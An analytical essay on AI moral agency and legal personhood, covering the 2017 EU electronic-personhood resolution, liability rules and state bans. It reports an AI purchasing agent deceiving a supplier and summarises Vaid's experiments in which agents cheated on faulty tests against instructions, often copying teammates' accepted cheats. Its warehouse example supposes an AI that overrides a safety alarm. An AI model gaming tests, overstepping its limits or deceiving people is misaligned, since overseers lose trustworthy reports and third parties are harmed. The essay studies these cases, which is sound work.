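Semler (2025) argues in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, an Oxford doctoral thesis, that moral agency does not require consciousness. Véliz, who co-supervised the thesis, holds that it does. Semler distinguishes "deontic" moral agents, whose actions can be wrong, from "responsible" moral agents, whom we can also hold responsible. On this distinction, a being can do wrong without being blameworthy, as a small child perhaps does. AI systems could be moral agents in principle, but Semler argues that existing ones have no mental states and so cannot act intentionally. They also show only minimal moral competence.

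On this account, the purchasing agent did not lie, because lying requires a belief and an intention to mislead. Semler thinks it is wrong to delegate moral decisions to such systems, even when their outputs are accurate, because a mere behaviour then replaces what should have been an action.

The denial of mental states is the most vulnerable part of this argument. Semler finished the thesis in January 2025, and AI agents have since become much better at carrying out long tasks on their own. The purchasing agent's behavior is difficult to explain without saying that it had a goal and some representation of what the supplier would believe. Those are close to List's conditions for intentional agency, which he treats as a much lower bar than moral agency. The objection applies less to Semler's claim about moral competence, which experiments can test.

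### What experiments have found

If a system responds to moral reasons, its judgements should change when something morally relevant changes and stay the same when nothing relevant does. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder examined this in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* (2025), giving the same dilemmas to language models and to samples of between 285 and 491 people. They sometimes reworded a question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. Most of the models leaned towards "no" with either wording and so reversed their advice, while the human participants did not.

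Another 2025 study, by Daniel Kilov and colleagues, tested whether models can pick out the morally relevant facts of a case. According to Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's summary, judges rated the models' moral reasoning at or above human level when those facts were clear, but below it when they were not. They nevertheless think frontier models now respond to morally important features more consistently across different framings than people typically do. Newer models have overtaken those used in both experiments, so the weaknesses may have shrunk.

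These experiments measured judgement, but we mostly blame people for what they do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The agents had instructions not to write code to get around the tests and to report any task they could not complete. Working alone, 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those that saw a cheat the system had accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

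People also follow bad examples. In a Dutch field experiment that Vaid cites, Kees Keizer and colleagues (2008) found that 69% of cyclists littered in an alley with graffiti on the wall, compared with 33% when the wall was clean. We still regard the cyclists who littered as moral agents. We blame people who go along with wrongdoing because we think they could have recognised it and refused, so a high rate of conformity does not by itself show that this ability is missing.

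Vaid's variations on the experiment are more informative than the 94% figure. An accepted cheat might suggest that no one takes the rule seriously, and many agents cited the acceptance as their reason for copying. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell from 96% to 68%, so the agents responded to a relevant fact, but only weakly. In another version, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, and 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat still cheated. Vaid suggests that the record may also have helped simply by showing agents working code.

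The agents' responses to messages are better evidence of sensitivity to reasons. With no label on the cheat, 54 of 84 agents cheated. When the cheating teammate recommended it, 53 did. When an honest teammate pointed out the faulty test and the rule, only 18 did. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite such a warning.

When one accepted cheat was visible, gpt-5.6-terra's cheating rate rose from 17% to 58%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so which model cheats more may depend on the setting.

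For List, such results are relevant because behaviour can show whether a system can make a moral judgement and act on it. They are not conclusive, since a model that always reports a faulty test may have good judgement or merely a well-trained habit. They should not affect the views of Himma or Véliz. As Naaman and Pasquale (2026) argue in *The Dangerous Politics of AI Consciousness*, tests alone cannot establish that a system is conscious, because someone still has to interpret the results.

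### Which entity would be the agent?

Suppose the glove supplier discovers the deception a week later. The copy of the model that made the false statement is no longer running. The model itself, meaning the trained network, is being used in a vast number of other conversations, many of them honest. The persona, a courteous buyer with a name and an email address, may be running on a different company's model by next month.

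Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, doubt that any of these has the lasting identity that responsibility requires. Personas can keep some characteristics from one running copy to another, but this is not enough to hold someone to a promise or, as Locke's account requires, to hold them responsible for a past act. They think identity might be easier to establish for some robots, such as one that cannot be backed up and whose hardware contains its long-term memory and does all of its thinking and nobody else's.

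Vaid's experiments illustrate the difficulty of deciding what to blame when an AI system misbehaves. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem 70% of the time if the same conversation continued, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure was 39%. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, never changed, so the habit of cheating belonged mainly to the conversation. Blaming the model would mean blaming many copies that had never seen the cheat, but a conversation is too short-lived to be a plausible legal person.

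The best candidate for moral agency is probably the whole deployed system, including its model, memory, instructions and permissions. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar similarly rule out bare models and look for a system with memory and stable commitments. A company can remain the same company when its staff change, and perhaps an AI system could remain the same system when its parts are replaced. But an operator can swap the underlying model overnight, and it would then be unclear whether a system that apologised to a supplier was the same one that had deceived the supplier.

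### Is consciousness what makes a person?

Even a clear case of moral agency might not be enough for personhood. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, separate the "juristic" personhood of companies from "natural" personhood, much as Chesterman separates instrumental from inherent reasons. They argue that an AI system could deserve natural personhood only if it had unified conscious experience that lasted over time and could be good or bad for it, because the law recognises human beings as rational creatures and enduring subjects of experience, and the same standard should apply to machines. A right not to be tortured, for example, would protect nobody if the system could not experience anything.

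Hoel and Aguirre think that current neural networks are unlikely to be conscious, and that any consciousness they had would be the wrong kind, partly because the systems increasingly work as swarms. But they do not reject AI personhood in principle. In *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, Hoel (2026) says it would be inappropriate to rule it out merely because the system runs on silicon. Their position requires consciousness as well as rationality, so an unconscious purchasing agent would have no claim to natural personhood even if we could rightly blame it.

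Howells-Whitaker and Lazar defend the contrary view using John Rawls's political philosophy. Rawls holds that two capacities are necessary and sufficient for someone to count as a full and equal member of society. One is a sense of justice, the capacity to understand fair terms of cooperation and act from them. The other is the capacity to form, revise and pursue a conception of one's own good. Someone with both can justify their conduct to others and has aims that others must take into account in return. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar argue that neither capacity requires feeling. They also think a liberal state should not make equal standing depend on a theory of consciousness that its citizens can reasonably reject.

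They do not believe that current AI systems have these capacities, or that they will appear unless developers deliberately build them in. They also would not simply give artificial persons the same rights as human beings.

One objection is that an unconscious system has no good of its own, because nothing can go well or badly for it. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer that some leading theories of welfare count knowledge or the achievement of one's aims as good in themselves, even if they bring no pleasure. This may not satisfy someone who is certain that nothing matters to a machine, and who could treat the conclusion as a reason to give up Rawls's conception of the person. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar oppose giving it up but concede that doing so may be defensible.

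Infants are the hardest case for the moral agency criterion, and they are a problem for both sides here too. Rawls's account has to rely on their potential to develop his two capacities. Hoel and Aguirre require rationality as well as consciousness, so they need a special reason to include infants.

Alexander and Simon combine the two approaches. Their possible criteria for natural personhood are reasoning, autonomy, lasting identity, sentience or consciousness, an ability to keep promises, and a robust inclination to act on appropriate moral principles, though they leave open which of these are necessary. The last criterion requires more than moral agency, because a human fraudster may have no such inclination and is still a person. By that standard, the purchasing agent's deception would be evidence that it was not a person, while on List's account we might be able to blame the agent for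 the deception.

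## Who would answer for harm if AI systems became legal persons without being moral agents?

A legal person can owe compensation without deserving blame. An AI system with legal personhood could therefore owe compensation, but it might have no money to pay it. The people who built the system or profited from it might owe nothing, because the system would be the responsible party. Much of the political argument about AI personhood has concerned this risk, particularly since the European Parliament took up the idea in 2017.

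### The resolution of February 2017

In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution passed on 16 February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to propose a law on robots and AI and to study several ways of compensating people whom robots harm. Paragraph 59 lists compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last option, 59(f), is to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that at least the most sophisticated could be electronic persons "responsible for making good any damage they may cause".

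The resolution was not binding. The Commission could refuse as long as it gave its reasons (EU Reporter, 2017). Even if it had agreed to everything, it would only have had to consider electronic personhood as one option among several.

The MEPs argued in recital AB that the more autonomous robots are, the less we can regard them as simple tools of their manufacturers, owners or users, and the less certain we can be that ordinary liability rules are sufficient. Suppose a delivery robot learns a new route from experience and knocks down a cyclist. The owner was not careless, and the manufacturer says the robot had no defect when it left the factory. Under the EU's product liability rules at the time, the cyclist would have had to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury. MEPs feared that people in this position would get no compensation.

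Moral agency plays no part in this argument. The resolution defines autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control, and calls it "of a purely technological nature". A robot could be autonomous in this sense without understanding that injuring cyclists is wrong. MEPs also accepted that responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". They kept those last words in a separate vote, which left open the possibility of later change.

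The first draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), went further than the final text. It proposed electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including an obligation to repair damage. A robot's compensation fund could have received investments, donations and payments for the robot's services, giving it something like an income. The draft also said that the more autonomous a robot is, the less responsibility other parties should bear. The final text reverses this, giving whoever trained the robot more responsibility as its autonomy increases. It also drops the mention of rights, although a robot that has to pay damages would need at least the right to own money.

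The European Parliament's own records give different results for the vote. Its online summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives 451 votes to 138, with 20 abstentions. According to the minutes in the Official Journal of the European Union (2017), MEPs passed the resolution by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The summary's figures come from an earlier vote on whether to keep a reference to strict liability in one recital. The minutes also show that 59(f) was much more controversial than the resolution as a whole, since an attempt to delete it failed by only 313 votes to 285.

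### Duties that no one can enforce

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the legal scholars Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant published an influential reply later in 2017. They agreed that the law could make a robot a person, because they saw legal personhood as an artifice that a legal system can confer on anything when doing so suits its purposes. They also saw it as divisible into separate rights and duties, as in Kurki's bundle theory, so they thought lawmakers should ask which ones a robot would have and what good each would do.

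To answer this, they proposed three purposes for a human legal system: to further the material interests of the legal persons it recognises, to enforce sufficiently weighty moral rights and duties, and to give preference to humans when their moral rights conflict with equally weighty rights of other entities. They admitted that the third purpose is speciesist. Anyone who thinks a conscious AI system would matter as much as a human will reject it, but little of their argument depends on it, because they doubted that existing robots had moral rights and thought people could choose not to build robots that did. Their argument rested mainly on the material interests of people and companies, which they expected electronic persons to damage.

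Bryson, Diamantis and Grant were mainly concerned that a legal person can have duties that no one can enforce. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person and could bring claims against states. It took another half-century to establish that the UN could be responsible for its own breaches. Bryson et al. found that there was still no reliable procedure for suing it.

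Governments created the International Tin Council by treaty, and it borrowed heavily to support the price of tin. When the price collapsed in 1985, the Council could not pay its debts. Its creditors tried to recover the money from the member states, but in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that the debts belonged to the Council alone. Courts sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the veil, but the judges found no rule that allowed them to do this with such an unusual entity. The creditors had to rely on a political settlement that covered only part of their losses.

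The case also weakens a common defence of the moral agency criterion, which holds that companies are acceptable legal persons because humans are behind them. The Tin Council had governments behind it, but its creditors still could not make those governments pay its debts.

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant expected people to use electronic persons as liability shields, giving the riskiest work to robots with little money. Courts could pierce the veil, holding the people behind a robot liable, but they do this rarely and unpredictably. It would not help if a robot had no human behind it, for instance because it kept operating after its creator lost interest. It would be unclear who should represent such a robot in court, and once its account was empty there would be no one left to pay. When a human wrongdoer has no money, the law can still impose prison or demand an apology, but neither is much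 use against a robot.

This argument is about accountability, so it does not depend on AI never being a moral agent. An AI system that was a moral agent but had no money would still be unable to compensate its victims. The three critics allowed that very careful planning might produce ways of holding robots to account. Their conclusion that purely synthetic entities should never become persons "either in law or fact" is therefore too strong. If the objection is that victims would go unpaid, a scheme that reliably paid them would answer it.

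### Who pays for a $1 million fire?

Suppose an AI entity manages a warehouse and has $100,000. It overrides a temperature alarm, and the resulting fire does $1 million of damage to a neighbour's house. The table compares three rules that a legislature could attach to the entity's personhood, assuming that the insurance covers whatever the entity cannot pay and that the owner can pay in full.

| Rule | Entity pays | Others pay | Neighbour's remaining loss |
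|---|---|---|---|
| Liability shield | $100,000 | Nothing | $900,000 |
| Compulsory insurance | $100,000 | Insurer: $900,000 | Nothing |
| Owner liability | $100,000 | Owner: $900,000 | Nothing |

Both alternatives to the shield could still leave the neighbour with a loss. The neighbour would lose $400,000 if the insurance policy has a limit of $500,000, or $600,000 if the owner has only $300,000. A compensation fund like the one MEPs suggested could cover these shortfalls, but then other contributors would pay for the fire.

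The rule also affects how likely a fire is. Suppose there is a 1% chance of such a fire each year and a $5,000 annual inspection would prevent it. The inspection is worth the money because it avoids an expected loss of $10,000 a year. But the owner of a shielded entity can lose only the $100,000 in its account, so the owner's expected loss is $1,000 a year and skipping the inspection saves money. In 1986 the economist Steven Shavell described this as the "judgment proof problem", in which people who cannot be made to pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to prevent it. Insurance solves the problem only if the insurer checks whether the inspections happen and charges more when they do not.

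Legal personhood can exist without the shield. In most American states, a general partnership is a legal entity separate from its partners, but the partners are still personally liable for its debts. A legislature could create electronic persons on the same terms. It could also create a shield without personhood, as in the Parliament's option of limited liability for people who pay into a fund. The neighbour's chances of compensation depend much more on these choices than on whether the warehouse system is a person.

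### What Europe did instead

In April 2018, more than 150 experts in fields including AI, law and ethics sent the European Commission an open letter opposing electronic personhood. They accused MEPs of overestimating robots and of wrongly assuming that no one could prove liability for damage caused by robots. They also objected to each possible legal model for the new status. If robots were treated like natural persons, they would have human rights, including a right to be paid. The company model requires human beings to represent and direct the entity, and a trust needs a human trustee.

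The letter's criticism of MEPs for overestimating robots is much less convincing now that AI agents carry out long tasks without anyone supervising each step. Its point about liability remains more convincing, because even when an agent acts unpredictably, the business that deployed it can usually still be identified.

A group of experts advising the Commission also rejected electronic personhood in 2019, for reasons that the warehouse example illustrates. Suing an electronic person that had no funds would be pointless, but giving it a fixed fund would in effect cap liability. Claimants would then try to avoid the cap by suing the people behind the system, as they already do with companies.

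The Parliament changed its position in October 2020, declaring in a resolution on civil liability that AI systems have neither legal personality nor human conscience. It considered personality unnecessary because harm from AI nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with a system. It proposed that operators of high-risk systems be liable even without fault and be required to carry insurance. But it also wanted to cap compensation at €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for property damage, so victims of a serious accident might not have recovered all their losses.

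The Commission did not adopt that plan. In 2022 it proposed a more modest directive to help victims prove fault in cases involving AI, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025. The main EU-wide rules on compensation are now in the Product Liability Directive of 2024, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects even if they were not careless. Courts must consider a system's ability to keep learning when they decide whether it was defective. They can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one.

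These rules would help the cyclist in the earlier example, but they do not cover purely financial losses. A supplier that lost money because a hospital's purchasing agent lied about a rival offer would have to rely on national law, probably by suing the hospital.

### State bans on AI personhood, and a proposal in Delaware

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law denies personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its statutory definition of a person in 2023. Utah's 2024 law forbids government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood in AI, animals, plants, bodies of water and the weather. The lists in Idaho and Utah suggest that legislators were at least as concerned about personhood for nature as for AI. A Kentucky bill focuses more on accountability. According to *Proposed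 Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026), it would confirm that AI is not a person and that no one can use it as a shield from criminal liability.

A ban on AI personhood prevents an AI system from being sued, but it does not ensure that anyone else can pay for the harm. In Idaho, the warehouse owner could still run the same system through an ordinary limited liability company with $100,000 in the bank. The neighbour would again be $900,000 short, unless the owner was personally at fault or a court pierced the corporate veil.

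Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the largest American companies, is considering a more permissive approach. *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026) describes a proposed type of company, the AIC, through which an AI agent could sign contracts, own property and be sued. The main safeguard would be a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial of something that the ordinary rules do not allow. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) reported in November that the law was still a proposal and that there was a big question about transparency.

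Under this proposal, the legal person would be the company, and the AI agent would manage it. This is a smaller step than making the agent itself a person. It is uncertain whether Utah's ban would apply to an AIC that did business there. Utah normally recognises Delaware companies, but a court might decide that a Delaware AIC amounted to AI personhood.

The more important change is that an AI agent would do the work of human managers. The directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation owe it duties of care and loyalty, and shareholders can sue them for breaking these duties. An AI manager could not pay damages itself, so the law would have to decide which humans, if any, should owe the duties. Supervision might catch misconduct early, but victims' compensation would depend mainly on how much capital or insurance an AIC must have.

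A company with no human behind it might be possible under existing law. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern argued in 2014 that someone could set up a limited liability company, bind it by agreement to follow a program's decisions, and then resign as its only member. It is doubtful that this would work, because many state laws dissolve a company with no members. If it did, the situation that worried Bryson, Diamantis and Grant would arise without any legislature choosing it.

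### Would legal status make AI systems easier to hold to account?

Supporters of legal status for AI systems argue that it would make the systems more answerable for their conduct. No one can sue an AI agent that has no legal status, and it may be hard to find out who was running it. A registered entity has a name, an address for legal papers and an account from which a court can order payment.

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein expect advanced AI systems to have goals that conflict with ours. They argue that such systems would have more reason to cooperate with us if they could own property, make contracts and sue for wrongs done to them. A system with property has something to lose if it harms people, whether or not it can feel guilt.

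The argument about registration is sound, but it does not require personhood. Cars have number plates that lead to a keeper and an insurer, and a legislature could demand something similar for AI agents. Salib and Goldstein's argument does require the system to own its money. This creates a risk for victims, because if the system owns its earnings, the system's owner can more plausibly say that the debts belong to the system too. A legislature could reduce this risk by granting property rights only to systems with enough insurance, or by keeping the owner liable for anything the system could not pay.

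Another reason for granting personhood is precaution, in case AI systems turn out to be conscious. Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argued in 2023 that we should give some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being conscious, and that some AI systems might meet this standard by 2030. If they are right, treating such systems purely as property could be a serious wrong. But a law could protect them from mistreatment without making them responsible for debts. Cruelty to a dog is a crime in many countries, and the dog's keeper can still be liable if it bites someone.
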